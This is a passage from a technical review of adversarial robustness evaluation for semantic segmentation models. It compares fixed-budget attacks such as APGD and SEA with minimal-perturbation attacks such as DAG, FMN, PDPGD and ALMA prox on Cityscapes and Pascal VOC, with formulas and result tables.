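| 12/255 | 28.1 ± 0.2 | 5.5 ± 0.3 |

The individual losses varied about as little. The seed study's mean mIoU of 69.0 ± 0.2 for the balanced masked loss at 4/255 looks wrong and may be a misprint. The single-run results give 67.4 for what should be the same attack, and a gap of 1.6 points is far too large for chance at that spread. The average can also be stable when results for individual images vary between seeds. If the attack was weak on different images with each seed, taking the strongest of three runs per image would still lower the score.

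More iterations strengthen the attack up to a point. Croce et al. ran SEA with 50, 100, 200, 300 and 500 iterations per loss and found that it improved substantially between 50 and 300. Increasing this to 500 lowered accuracy and mIoU by only about 0.1 points at both 8/255 and 12/255, so they used 300.

This plateau suggests that running the optimiser for longer would help little with these three losses on this model, but the attack may still have missed the worst perturbation. At 12/255, Matyasko and colleagues later combined runs with several values of q and brought accuracy on the same model 0.9 points below SEA's result. Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than adding 200 iterations had. A tester who uses plain PGD, or a model on which the loss climbs more slowly, needs to check again whether the score has stopped falling, because 300 iterations may not be enough.

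### Memory and running time

Each iteration of APGD takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Checking for stalls adds almost no computation, because the forward pass already provides the loss. The intermediate results of the network's layers have to stay in memory for the backward pass, and their size grows with the number of pixels. Rony and colleagues reported that one gradient on a full Cityscapes image took 22 GiB for HRNetV2 W48, a convolutional network. Because their graphics cards had 40 GB of memory, they left out every model that needed more, including DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone and the larger SegFormers.

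The number of iterations affects only the running time. Rony and colleagues needed a day to run 500 iterations on the Cityscapes validation set with their largest model, which is roughly a third of a second per gradient and nearly three minutes per image. At the same speed, SEA's three runs of 300 iterations would take about 43 hours for one model at one budget.

Halving both sides of an image cuts a convolutional network's memory use and running time to roughly a quarter. This saved Halmosi and colleagues considerable computation, because they halved their Cityscapes images and had 280 combinations of model, dataset and attack to run. They may also have halved the images because they had trained their own Cityscapes models at that size. They do, however, name the "prohibitive cost" of a wider study as the main reason they explored few variations in training.

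Too few iterations make the model look more robust than it is. A smaller image gives the attacker fewer colour values to change and the model less detail, so the score could move in either direction. Testing fewer images mainly adds noise. Croce et al. used 160 random images from the 1,449 in the Pascal VOC validation set for a comparison with the attack of Rony and colleagues. If an attack succeeds on half of such a sample, the standard error is about four percentage points, which is larger than many published differences between losses.

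## Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation

The losses and step-size rules described so far are for attacks with a fixed ε. A minimal-perturbation attack instead searches for the smallest perturbation that works on each image. It must make the model misclassify nearly every pixel, then shrink the perturbation while keeping those pixels misclassified. The main attack of this kind on segmentation models is ALMA prox, which Rony and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2023.

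### One constraint per pixel

In its strict form, the problem has a separate condition for each labelled pixel a:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_k f(x+\delta)_{ak} \neq y_a \ \text{ for every } a, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^{D}.$$

A single δ must meet all of these conditions, so the pixel that is hardest to flip can determine how large δ must be. If one pixel in the middle of a road flips only at 3/255, the smallest perturbation is at least 3/255, even if 0.3/255 is enough for all the others.

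Lowering the requirement to 99% of the labelled pixels removes most of this sensitivity. On a fully labelled Cityscapes image, the attack may then leave about 21,000 pixels correct. The released code for DAG, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2017, already stopped at 99%. Their paper describes an attack that runs until every targeted pixel is wrong, but on Cityscapes this rarely happens even after hundreds of iterations. Rony and colleagues kept the 99% threshold and argue that a small norm is stronger evidence when the attack has met such a strict criterion.

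### DAG and the attacks adapted from classification

DAG starts with δ = 0 and looks only at the pixels that are still correct. For each of them it takes the gap between the logit of the true class and the highest other logit. It adds up the gaps, computes the gradient g of the sum with respect to the image, and takes a step that reduces it:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \eta\, \frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty}.$$

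The division sets the largest change in each step to η. DAG repeats the step until 99% of the pixels are misclassified, then returns the accumulated perturbation. Nothing in the procedure makes δ smaller, so the attack finds a sufficient perturbation without searching for the smallest one.

The first step alone gives δ a norm of 0.77/255 with η = 0.003, or 0.26/255 with η = 0.001. Both are larger than 0.24/255, the median norm that ALMA prox needed for the whole attack on one Cityscapes model.

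PGD needs a value of ε, but a tester can use binary search to find the smallest value at which the attack succeeds. Rony and colleagues ran PGD 13 times per image and halved the range of possible values after each run, which located the smallest ε to within about 0.03/255. Each run had 40 iterations, so each image took 520 gradient computations.

When PGD fails at some ε, the search moves to larger values, which is correct only if no smaller perturbation would succeed. But PGD can also fail because 40 iterations were too few or the loss was poor. If that happens at ε = 0.5, the middle of the full range, the search never tries a value below 0.5. This may explain why the median perturbation size for PGD with cross-entropy was 255/255 on some models.

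Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) adjusts ε during a single run. According to *HO-FMN* (2024), the attack multiplies ε by 1 − γ if the current image fools the model and by 1 + γ if it does not. With γ at 5%, a success at 1/255 lowers ε to 0.95/255, and a failure raises it to 1.05/255, so ε should settle close to the boundary between success and failure. For segmentation, Rony and colleagues averaged the loss over the labelled pixels and counted the attack as successful once the model misclassified 99% of them. With this criterion, FMN raises ε by the same factor whether the model misclassifies 98% of the pixels or none.

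Matyasko and Chau's PDPGD, proposed for classifiers in 2021, treats the search as a contest between δ and a set of weights. In the version for segmentation, each labelled pixel has a weight $\omega_a$, and the attack works on

$$\Big(1 - \sum_a \omega_a\Big)\,\|\delta\|_\infty + \sum_a \omega_a L_a,$$

where $L_a$ is a loss that is high while pixel a is still correct. Steps on δ lower this sum, and steps on the weights raise it, which shifts weight to the pixels that resist. The norm gets the weight that the pixels leave over. Because all the weights have to share a total of 1, a change at some pixels affects every other pixel and the norm as well.

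Rony and colleagues also criticise PDPGD's optimiser because it rescales the gradient step separately for each colour value but doesn't apply the same scaling in the step that reduces the norm. Even in convex problems, this kind of mismatch can lead to a point that isn't the solution.

### How ALMA prox handles a million constraints

ALMA prox is based on an augmented Lagrangian method, which replaces constraints with penalties and adjusts their strength as it goes. It first needs a differentiable version of the constraint. For a pixel with logits $u_{ak}$, of which $u_{a(1)}$ is the largest and $u_{a(3)}$ the third largest, define

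$$c_a = \frac{u_{a,y_a} - \max_{k \neq y_a} u_{ak}}{u_{a(1)} - u_{a(3)}}.$$

This ratio is positive when the pixel is classified correctly and negative when it is misclassified. The attack requires $c_a$ to be below zero by a small margin. If the logits for road, pavement and car are 4, 2 and 1 and the true class is road, $c_a$ is 2/3. If the attack changes the logits to 2.5, 3 and 1, $c_a$ becomes −0.25. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, so it can be compared between pixels whose logits differ in scale.

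Each pixel also has a multiplier $\mu_a$, which sets the current strength of its penalty, and a parameter $\rho_a$, which controls how fast the penalty steepens. The penalty is

$$P(c, \rho, \mu) = \begin{cases} \mu c + \mu\rho c^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\rho^2 c^3 & \text{if } c \ge 0, \\[4pt] \dfrac{\mu c}{1 - \max(1,\rho)\,c} & \text{if } c < 0. \end{cases}$$

For a correct pixel, the penalty rises at least in proportion to c. For a wrong pixel, the penalty is negative, which rewards meeting the constraint, but it never falls below −μ. The penalty's slope shrinks as a wrong pixel moves away from the decision boundary. With ρ at its starting value of 0.01, the slope is about μ at c = 2/3, 0.64μ at c = −0.25 and 0.25μ at c = −1. A wrong pixel far past the boundary therefore has less influence on the next step, much as it does under the Jensen-Shannon loss.

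Unlike those losses, the multipliers record how each pixel has behaved so far. In such methods, the new multiplier is normally the slope of the penalty at the current value of c. A pixel that stays wrong gradually loses weight, while one that stays correct gains weight, slowly at first and faster once the attack has raised the pixel's ρ. ALMA prox adjusts all these weights in a single run, without the search that Carlini and Wagner's attack needs.

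Some pixels may never flip at a small norm, and their multipliers would keep rising and force the perturbation to grow. The attack therefore masks the pixels with the largest $c_a$, which it is least likely to flip. It masks none in the first iteration and increases the masked share linearly to 1% by the end of the run. Masked cross-entropy differs in that it leaves out pixels that the attack has already flipped.

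Rony and colleagues tested the mask on a DeepLabV3+ model for Cityscapes. Ignoring 1% of the pixels produced slightly smaller perturbations than trying to flip every pixel, but dropping that 1% gradually rather than from the start made no visible difference. The same masks did not help PDPGD. Dropping a pixel in that attack changes the relative weights of all the others, and the weights began to oscillate.

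The last device is a common factor w that multiplies every $c_a$, which sets the balance between the penalties and the norm. After each iteration, the attack checks what share of the labelled pixels is misclassified. If the share is below 99%, it divides w by 0.98, which strengthens the penalties. Otherwise the iteration counts as successful, and the attack divides w by 1.02, which weakens the penalties and lets the perturbation shrink. w starts at 1, its maximum, and cannot fall below 0.1, which it would reach after about 117 successful iterations in a row. An increase followed by a decrease leaves w slightly higher than before, so an attack that hovers around the 99% threshold gradually puts more weight on misclassifying pixels.

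### The gradient step and the proximal step

With all these parts in place, the attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_\infty + \sum_{a \in \text{mask}} P(w\,c_a, \rho_a, \mu_a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^{D}.$$

The penalties are smooth, so an ordinary gradient step can lower them. The norm is harder to lower this way because its gradient involves only the largest entry of δ. Gradient descent would lower that entry a little until another became the largest, then repeat this across millions of colour values. ALMA prox therefore alternates between a gradient step on the penalties and a proximal step on the norm.

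The proximal step looks for a perturbation p that stays close to the current δ but has a smaller norm:

$$\min_{p} \ \tfrac{1}{2}\|p-\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda \|p\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+p \in [0,1]^{D}.$$

The step size λ sets how much weight a smaller norm gets. The solution p is δ with every entry clipped to the range from −β to β, where β is the norm of p. PGD's projection clips δ in the same way using ε, but the tester chooses ε, while ALMA prox computes a new β in each iteration.

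For example, suppose a perturbation has three colour values, δ = (0.5, 0.2, −0.1), λ is 0.1, and the limits of the image range have no effect. Lowering β from 0.5 at first changes only the first value. Each small reduction in β lowers the norm term by λ times that reduction and raises the distance term by about (0.5 − β) times it. The two changes balance when 0.5 − β = 0.1, so β is 0.4 and the result is (0.4, 0.2, −0.1).

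With λ = 0.4, β falls far enough to cut the second value as well. The condition becomes

$$(0.5 - \beta) + (0.2 - \beta) = 0.4,$$

which gives β = 0.15 and the result (0.15, 0.15, −0.1). In both cases the cuts add up to λ. If λ were 0.8 or more, the step would erase the perturbation altogether.

This rule no longer holds when some values reach the limits of the image range. Rony and colleagues prove that the problem still has a single best β, between 0 and the largest entry of δ after clipping to the valid range. They find it by ternary search, which evaluates the objective at one third and two thirds of the interval and discards the outer third next to the worse point.

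In the example with λ = 0.1, the interval runs from 0 to 0.5, and the two points are 0.167 and 0.333. The objective is 0.073 at the lower point and 0.047 at the upper one, so the search continues between 0.167 and 0.5. It needs at most 29 rounds to locate β to within 0.00001. None of these rounds involves the network, so they take little computation. On random vectors of 262,144 values, the search was generally faster and more accurate than three standard iterative algorithms for the same problem.

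One refinement remains. Like PAdam, ALMA prox adapts the step to each colour value. It divides the gradient by a vector s, whose entries are the square roots of running averages of the squared gradient. In the language of optimisation, s defines a diagonal metric. The gradient step becomes

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \lambda\, \frac{g}{s},$$

with the division done entry by entry. PAdam also averages the gradient g itself, which ALMA prox does not. The step size λ falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 during the run, or from about 0.26/255 to 0.03/255.

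Unlike PDPGD, ALMA prox applies the same scaling in the proximal step, where it replaces the squared distance with $\sum_i s_i (p_i - \delta_i)^2$. This weights each cut by $s_i$. If every entry of s were 0.5, λ = 0.1 would cut the example to (0.3, 0.2, −0.1) instead of (0.4, 0.2, −0.1).

The metric also changes the effect of the common factor w. When w weakens all the penalties, g and s shrink together, so the gradient step stays about the same once the running average has adjusted. But the smaller entries in s make the proximal step reduce the perturbation more. The benchmark doesn't test the attack without the scaling factor or without the metric, so it is unclear how much either contributes.

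### Norms on ordinary models

Rony and colleagues ran the attacks on the validation images of Pascal VOC 2012 and Cityscapes. They attacked seven ordinarily trained models, including convolutional networks on both datasets and two sizes of the transformer SegFormer on Cityscapes. ALMA prox, FMN and PDPGD ran for 500 iterations per image, and DAG for up to 500. If an attack never reached the 99% threshold, the researchers recorded a norm of 255/255, the full range of a colour value.

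The table gives results for three of the models in the untargeted setting. Each cell gives the median norm over the images, followed by the mean, in units of 1/255.

| Attack | Pascal VOC, DeepLabV3+ ResNet-50 | Cityscapes, DeepLabV3+ ResNet-50 | Cityscapes, SegFormer MiT-B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 80.10 / 120.93 | 255.00 / 236.77 | 255.00 / 188.15 |
| PGD with logit-ratio loss | 7.22 / 26.42 | 17.75 / 24.23 | 84.22 / 102.80 |
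| DAG, step 0.003 | 5.69 / 6.63 | 6.30 / 7.51 | 8.83 / 9.02 |
| DAG, step 0.001 | 5.23 / 8.22 | 5.95 / 9.39 | 8.59 / 53.65 |
| FMN | 0.46 / 38.34 | 1.97 / 96.57 | 1.08 / 6.42 |
| PDPGD | 0.73 / 1.77 | 1.06 / 2.82 | 1.39 / 3.05 |
| ALMA prox | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.24 / 0.26 | 0.33 / 0.33 |

On Cityscapes with DeepLabV3+, the median perturbation found by ALMA prox is less than a quarter the size of PDPGD's and about 1/26 the size of DAG's with the larger step. A tester who used only DAG would have concluded that the model typically withstands perturbations of several colour levels.

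The choice of loss also strongly affects PGD's results. Replacing cross-entropy with a loss based on the logit ratio lowered PGD's median perturbation size on this model from 255 to 17.75. Splitting the 40 iterations into four random starts of ten raised the median back to 255, probably because ten iterations are too few for an image with two million pixels. The same change had helped on Pascal VOC.

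The choice between median and mean matters most for FMN. On Pascal VOC, its median is lower than PDPGD's, but its mean is more than twenty times PDPGD's. On Cityscapes with DeepLabV3+, FMN found perturbations below 2/255 for about half of the images and failed on about 35%. The failures account for roughly 89 of the 97 units in the mean.

The median doesn't reveal failures that affect fewer than half of the images. The mean depends heavily on the value assigned to a failure, and using 255/255 is only a convention. DAG's smaller step has a milder version of the same problem, because it gives slightly lower medians than the larger step but runs out of iterations more often. On SegFormer, its mean of 53.65 suggests that it failed on nearly a fifth of the images. ALMA prox has almost equal medians and means on all three models, so it rarely, if ever, failed.

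Better perturbations take longer to compute. On Cityscapes with DeepLabV3+, ALMA prox needed 162 seconds per image, PDPGD 161 and FMN 155. DAG with the larger step needed 20 seconds, because it stops as soon as 99% of the pixels are misclassified. On some other models, ALMA prox was up to a fifth slower than PDPGD, but the attacks ran on shared computers, so small differences are unreliable.

### Reading a curve of failures

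A curve can show both the typical norm of the perturbations and how often the attack failed. The horizontal axis gives a norm r, and the vertical axis gives the percentage of images for which the attack found no successful perturbation of norm r or less. The curve starts near 100%, falls as r grows, and crosses 50% at the median norm. If it levels off above zero, the height of the plateau is the percentage of images on which the attack failed.

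For DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes, the curve for ALMA prox reaches zero before a norm of 0.55/255. FMN's curve drops to about half by 2/255 and then flattens at roughly 35%. DAG's curve is still at about 25% at 8/255.

The same plot can compare attacks or models. When several attacks are run on one model, the strongest attack has the lowest curve, because the smallest successful perturbation can be no larger than any that an attack finds. A higher curve suggests a more robust model when the same attack is run on several models, provided that it works equally well on all of them, which is hard to verify.

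In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) recommend such curves for image classifiers because a ranking at one ε may not hold at another. When they moved ε away from the customary value, each of the ten ImageNet models they ranked under the ℓ∞ norm shifted by at least two places. Rankings of segmentation models could also change with ε. But while a classifier's curve shows how many images the model still gets right, the segmentation curve shows only how many have less than 99% of their pixels wrong, so an image with 98% of its pixels wrong still counts as an attack failure.

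### Targeted attacks

In the targeted tests, the attack had to make the model assign at least 99% of the labelled pixels to chosen classes. On Pascal VOC, the target was background for the whole image, which makes every object disappear from the prediction. Cityscapes has no background class, so Rony and colleagues used a typical street layout as the target. They found the most common label at each position in the training images, then drew a smoother version by hand, with road at the bottom and sky at the top.

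The medians and means below are again in units of 1/255.

| Attack | Pascal VOC, DeepLabV3+ ResNet-50 | Cityscapes, DeepLabV3+ ResNet-50 | Cityscapes, SegFormer MiT-B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 0.37 / 0.43 | 3.49 / 3.71 | 1.87 / 1.92 |
| DAG, step 0.003 | 4.21 / 4.50 | 11.34 / 12.96 | 9.82 / 10.06 |
| FMN | 0.42 / 0.45 | 255.00 / 254.36 | 255.00 / 255.00 |
| PDPGD | 0.28 / 0.36 | 14.51 / 14.41 | 19.26 / 19.20 |
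| ALMA prox | 0.25 / 0.26 | 1.15 / 1.17 | 0.65 / 0.66 |

On Pascal VOC, the targeted attack is easier than the untargeted one. Most pixels are already background, the target class, so the targeted attack has to change only the objects, whereas the untargeted attack must also change the background. On Cityscapes, the targeted attack is harder because it must produce a specific class rather than any wrong class. Against DeepLabV3+, the targeted version of ALMA prox needs almost five times the norm of the untargeted version.

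PGD with cross-entropy is one of the worst untargeted attacks on Cityscapes but the second-best targeted one. This is probably because a targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy for the target class instead of raising it for the true class. The gradient then shrinks at pixels that have reached the target, so the attack concentrates on those that haven't and avoids the weakness that makes cross-entropy perform poorly in untargeted attacks. PDPGD and FMN did better in the untargeted tests but do badly here, so a minimal-perturbation attack that works well in one setting may not work in the other.

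### A model trained to be robust

Rony and colleagues also attacked two DeepLabV3 models trained with DDC-AT, one per dataset. They left PGD out because it had done so poorly on the ordinary models.

| Attack | Pascal VOC, untargeted | Cityscapes, untargeted | Cityscapes, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG, step 0.003 | 12.05 / 25.96 | 16.99 / 25.81 | 31.60 / 69.84 |
| FMN | 1.28 / 75.66 | 37.54 / 128.67 | 255.00 / 255.00 |
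| PDPGD | 3.53 / 11.86 | 43.61 / 58.10 | 255.00 / 255.00 |
| ALMA prox | 0.78 / 2.17 | 0.81 / 1.01 | 3.64 / 3.92 |

ALMA prox typically needs a perturbation of less than one colour level (1/255) to attack the Cityscapes model successfully. DAG, FMN and PDPGD typically need 17/255 or more, over twice the usual budget of 8/255, so they make the model look more robust than it is. ALMA prox's mean over the 500 images is 1.01 levels, which allows for one failure at most, because each failure would add 0.51. On Pascal VOC, the mean is well above the median, and about eight failures among the 1,449 images would explain the gap.

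Fooling the DDC-AT model on Cityscapes still takes a perturbation with two to three times the norm required for most ordinary models. This ratio is only a rough measure of the training's effect, because the ordinary models were given images of 2048 × 1024 pixels, the DDC-AT model was given images at half that size, and the architectures differ.

ALMA prox can also fail where a simpler attack succeeds. In *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) ran ALMA prox, DAG and PDPGD on several PSPNets for Cityscapes. ALMA prox could not reach 99% on a considerable share of the images for the DDC-AT model and another model trained on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images. DAG, which they otherwise call rather weak, was the most successful of the three attacks on both models. ALMA prox did reach 99% on models trained entirely on perturbed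 images, even though these models were more robust overall. They speculate that the mixed training interferes with the gradients that ALMA prox uses.

They record failures differently from Rony and colleagues, giving a failed attack an infinite norm, which rules out a mean and leaves only the curve. They also record the share of pixels that each attack made wrong, so an attack that stopped at 93% fails at the 99% level but succeeds at the 90% level. The curves for 90% are less informative than they appear, because an attack that aims for 99% and succeeds returns a perturbation large enough for 99%, even if a smaller one would have made 90% of the pixels wrong.

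The supplement to Halmosi and colleagues' 2024 paper takes a more favourable view of ALMA prox than the 2023 paper did, calling it clearly the best choice where small perturbations are enough. They found that DDC-AT models resist only perturbations below about 0.5/255, compared with 0.25/255 for ordinary models. They do not say why ALMA prox now did better on these models, but a difference in how the images were processed may have contributed. The 2023 paper processed images in separate blocks, at least for its fixed-budget attacks, whereas the 2024 paper attacked whole images at half size.

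For models that retain some robustness up to about 16/255, other attacks found smaller perturbations than ALMA prox on some images. Halmosi and colleagues kept ALMA prox's original settings, which Rony and colleagues had used mostly on models that fail below 1/255. Larger steps or more iterations might help ALMA prox on stronger models.

### Perturbations smaller than one colour level

None of the attacks that Rony and colleagues compared rounds its result to an 8-bit image, and rounding erases any change below 0.5/255. ALMA prox had a median norm of 0.24/255 against DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes, so saving the perturbed images as ordinary 8-bit files would undo the attack for at least half of them.

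A difference between two models at 0.24/255 and 0.40/255 therefore doesn't directly matter to an attacker who uses ordinary image files. Halmosi and colleagues make the same argument when they call DDC-AT's advantage over ordinary training practically insignificant. Neither group measured the smallest perturbation that still works after rounding.

### Work since 2024

ALMA prox still appears to be the strongest published minimal-perturbation attack on segmentation models. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes it as an advance on FGSM and PGD because its perturbations have much smaller norms. Most newer work uses a fixed perturbation budget. The white-box attacks in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark of segmentation and detection models, include FGSM, PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD but no minimal-perturbation attack. EroSeg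 and TsallisPGD, both from 2026, also limit the perturbation to a given ε.

*SegPAR* (2026) measures a perturbation by how many pixels the attacker changes, regardless of how much each one changes. It fixes that number in advance rather than minimizing it, and tries to make as many labels as possible differ from the model's original prediction. The attacker sees only the predicted map, so it cannot use gradient methods such as ALMA prox.

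## Whether the two forms of attack agree

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) treats one form of attack as a way to find how low a score can fall within a given budget, and the other as a way to find how large a budget it takes to lower the score by a given amount. The two answers have one number in common but can otherwise rank the same models differently.

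### The number they share

For image n, let $A_n(\varepsilon)$ be the lowest pixel accuracy that any perturbation within ε can produce, and let $r_n$ be the smallest norm that makes at least 99% of the labelled pixels wrong. If $r_n$ is larger than ε, every perturbation within ε leaves more than 1% of the pixels correct. If it is not, at least one perturbation within ε leaves 1% or less. So

$$r_n > \varepsilon \iff A_n(\varepsilon) > 0.01.$$

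Let q(ε) be the share of images for which this holds. A tester can use the minimal norms to plot the failure curve and read q(ε) as its height at ε, or run a fixed-budget attack at ε and count the images that keep more than 1% of their pixels.

For an image classifier, q(ε) would be the whole story. An image's one label is either right or wrong, so q(ε) is the robust accuracy at ε, and Scionis and colleagues can draw a classifier's entire robustness curve from one norm per image. In segmentation, q(ε) only limits the average accuracy $\bar A(\varepsilon)$ to the range

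$$0.01\,q \;\le\; \bar A(\varepsilon) \;\le\; q + 0.01\,(1-q).$$

If half the images survive by the 99% criterion, average accuracy may be anywhere from 0.5% to 50.5%, and if all of them survive, it may be anywhere from 1% to 100%. Average accuracy can be estimated closely from q, the share of images that survive, only when q is close to zero, and it must then be about 1% or less.

Pixel accuracy under a fixed-size attack also does not determine how many images meet the 99% criterion. In the 2026 comparison by Matyasko and colleagues, masked cross-entropy left 6.5% of the pixels correct on an ordinary Cityscapes PSPNet at 0.25/255. Even if this is the true worst case, 5.6% of the images could stay fully correct while the rest fall to 1% and meet the criterion, or every image could keep 6.5% of its pixels correct and none would meet it.

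A few pixels that are hard to flip can make the two measures disagree. Suppose 98% of an image's pixels flip at 1/255 and the other 2% flip only at 20/255. Accuracy is already down to 2% at 1/255, but the minimal norm is 20/255 because the attack has to flip 99% of the pixels, including half of the resistant ones. In a second image, all the pixels flip at 9/255 and none flip below that. The first image is more than twice as robust by minimal norm, but at a budget of 8/255 its accuracy is 2%, while the second image's is 100%.

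Minimal norms for every possible threshold would remove the ambiguity. If $q_\nu(\varepsilon)$ is the share of images that need more than ε before a share ν of their pixels is wrong, then

$$\bar A(\varepsilon) = \int_0^1 q_{1-a}(\varepsilon)\, da.$$

However, each run of ALMA prox targets a single ν, so even a rough approximation of this integral would take many runs per image.

These relations hold for the true minima, but attacks find only upper bounds on them. A successful perturbation from either form of attack still always counts as a result for the other. If a fixed-budget attack makes 99% of an image's pixels wrong at 4/255, the minimal norm for that image is at most 4/255, even if ALMA prox returned a larger one.

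### Fitting a minimal perturbation into the budget

To score ALMA prox at 8/255, a tester has to make any perturbation with a larger norm fit that budget. The tester can clip it, which reduces only the colour changes above 8/255, or rescale it, which multiplies every change by the same factor. For example, clipping turns changes of 16, 6 and −2 colour levels into 8, 6 and −2, while rescaling turns them into 8, 3 and −1. Halmosi and colleagues call their converted perturbations clipped, but the formula in their paper rescales them.

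The conversion puts the minimal-perturbation attack at a disadvantage. If ALMA prox causes 99% of pixels to be misclassified at 0.25/255, it leaves 97% of the budget unused and does not attack the remaining pixels. Halmosi and colleagues report 0.83% accuracy for an ordinary Cityscapes DeepLabV3 after converted ALMA prox, just under the 1% of pixels that the attack may leave correctly classified.

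The disadvantage is greater on robust models, where perturbations exceed the budget. ALMA prox has optimised a perturbation for, say, 20/255, and the conversion weakens it with no further optimisation. The shrinking budget of Croce, Singh and Hein also cuts perturbations down, but APGD continues optimising after each cut.

### Running a fixed-budget attack at many values of ε

The opposite conversion runs a fixed-budget attack at a series of budgets and records the smallest one at which 99% of the pixels are wrong. This makes the fixed-budget attack's result less precise. If the series steps from 24/255 to 32/255, an image that needs 25/255 is recorded as needing 32/255. The fixed-budget attack's loss function also covers all the pixels, whereas ALMA prox gradually drops the 1% that are hardest to flip.

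On the other hand, the fixed-budget attack is run in full at every ε, while ALMA prox searches for the smallest norm in a single run. How much this helps the fixed-budget attack depends on how long each run is. Rony and colleagues made this kind of conversion when they used a binary search over ε with PGD. PGD did badly, but each of its 13 runs had only 40 iterations.

Croce and colleagues made the same conversion with much better attacks. They used 160 random images from Pascal VOC and two models, their tiny adversarially trained model and an ordinarily trained one with the same architecture. They compared ALMA prox, run with its default settings for 500 iterations, with APGD using masked cross-entropy, run for 300 iterations, and with SEA, their ensemble of three losses. They counted an image as robust at ε if the attack could not get 99% of its pixels misclassified within that budget.

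The three attacks performed about equally on the ordinary model at budgets from 0.25/255 to 2/255, with SEA slightly ahead at most budgets. On the adversarially trained model, their results differed widely. At 32/255, APGD succeeded on all 160 images, while ALMA prox failed on 77% of them. The standard error of the 77% figure is about three percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap.

Croce and colleagues add that APGD used fewer iterations than ALMA prox. This is true at any one budget, such as 32/255, where APGD needed one run of 300 iterations per image and ALMA prox needed 500. It probably isn't true for the whole curve, because the plot for the robust model in their supplement marks ten budgets, from 6/255 to 80/255. Ten fresh runs would take 3,000 iterations per image for APGD and 9,000 for SEA, while ALMA prox would still take 500.

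The default settings are a more plausible explanation for ALMA prox's poor results. Its step size starts at about 0.26/255 and shrinks, so a colour value needs well over a hundred steps in the same direction to move by 32/255, and the proximal step keeps pulling it back. On the ordinary model, about eight such steps cover 2/255, the largest budget tested there. The experiment did not include ALMA prox with larger steps.

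### Minimal-perturbation attacks at 8/255

Halmosi and colleagues converted in the other direction, scoring ALMA prox, DAG and PDPGD at a fixed budget of 8/255 as part of their set of ten attacks. The table gives the image-wise mIoU, in per cent, of six DeepLabV3 models for Cityscapes under each of these three attacks and, for comparison, under the fixed-budget Jensen-Shannon attack. In the model names, "half" and "all" give the share of perturbed images in each training batch, and the attack named is the one used in training. DDC-AT also perturbs half of each batch.

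| Training | No attack | ALMA prox | DAG, step 0.001 | DAG, step 0.003 | PDPGD | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.18 | 1.87 | 5.48 | 1.04 | 1.48 | 0.67 |
| DDC-AT | 49.63 | 1.35 | 45.29 | 20.80 | 11.22 | 0.74 |
| PGD, half | 48.28 | 1.73 | 35.25 | 13.24 | 9.88 | 0.58 |
| SegPGD, half | 45.91 | 1.37 | 27.67 | 9.31 | 1.75 | 1.12 |
| PGD, all | 33.37 | 30.86 | 33.51 | 33.51 | 32.34 | 17.15 |
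| SegPGD, all | 32.68 | 30.53 | 32.80 | 32.80 | 31.87 | 25.14 |

On the first four models, ALMA prox is nearly as damaging as the Jensen-Shannon attack despite its handicap. DAG and PDPGD are already less damaging than those two attacks on the three of these models that were trained on some perturbed images. For DAG, this is consistent with the large perturbation norms that Rony and colleagues measured on their Cityscapes DDC-AT model.

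ALMA prox has little effect on the two models trained entirely on perturbed images. It lowers the PGD-trained model's score by 2.5 points, compared with 16.2 for the Jensen-Shannon attack. After conversion, DAG leaves both models with scores slightly above their clean scores.

The conversion must account for some of this, but the table can't show how much. However, Croce and colleagues judged ALMA prox by its own 99% criterion, so the competing attacks had to be converted instead, and ALMA prox still did worse. They tested different models, but ALMA prox was weaker whichever attack had to be converted, so it is probably a poor attack on strongly robust models, at least with its default settings.

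Its results on the tiny Pascal VOC model support the same conclusion. Converted ALMA prox lowered accuracy from 92.75% to 90.63%, while the ten attacks together lowered it to 71.84%.

The tiny model's image-wise mIoU is harder to believe. It fell from 74.07% to 19.25% under ALMA prox, although the attack lowered accuracy by only two points and class-wise mIoU was still 64.65%. Such a small change to the prediction could hardly have ruined the objects in most images. Either stray pixels added classes absent from the image, each counted as a zero, or the clean and attacked scores were computed by different rules. All ten attacks together lower the figure to 13.20%, so about nine tenths of the fall occurs under an attack that barely changes the prediction. This weakens the evidence that the model sacrifices small objects. The Cityscapes results show no such drop.

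The Pascal VOC results also don't seem to match the described set-up. According to the supplement by Halmosi and colleagues, the minimal-perturbation attacks ignored background pixels, which would handicap them further. Yet ALMA prox left only 0.90% of all pixels correct on an ordinary DeepLabV3, and background makes up 74% of the dataset. An attack that ignored the background would be unlikely to flip nearly all of it, so the actual runs may have included it.

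### Both forms on the same models

Halmosi and Jelasity avoided conversion in their 2023 preprint by running both kinds of attack on the same PSPNets for Cityscapes. For the fixed-budget test, they used ε = 0.03, or about 8/255, and kept the lowest score from five attack runs for each image. One of the models was trained with CIRA+, their own attack, which disturbs the network's internal features as well as its output.

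| Training | Clean mIoU | mIoU at ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 0.36 |
| DDC-AT | 71.70 | 0.51 |
| PGD, half perturbed | 69.00 | 0.68 |
| CIRA+ with 3 steps, all perturbed | 54.88 | 9.60 |
| PGD, all perturbed | 42.47 | 10.13 |

The minimal-perturbation attacks ranked the same two models highest and also showed a difference that the fixed-budget attacks had not. Most images needed a much larger perturbation on the PGD model than on the CIRA+ model, but the PGD model also had somewhat more images that needed only a very small one. Halmosi and Jelasity therefore prefer the CIRA+ model for perturbations up to 0.015 (about 4/255), roughly where they expect people to start noticing the change, and the PGD model for larger ones. At ε = 0.03 the two are almost tied.

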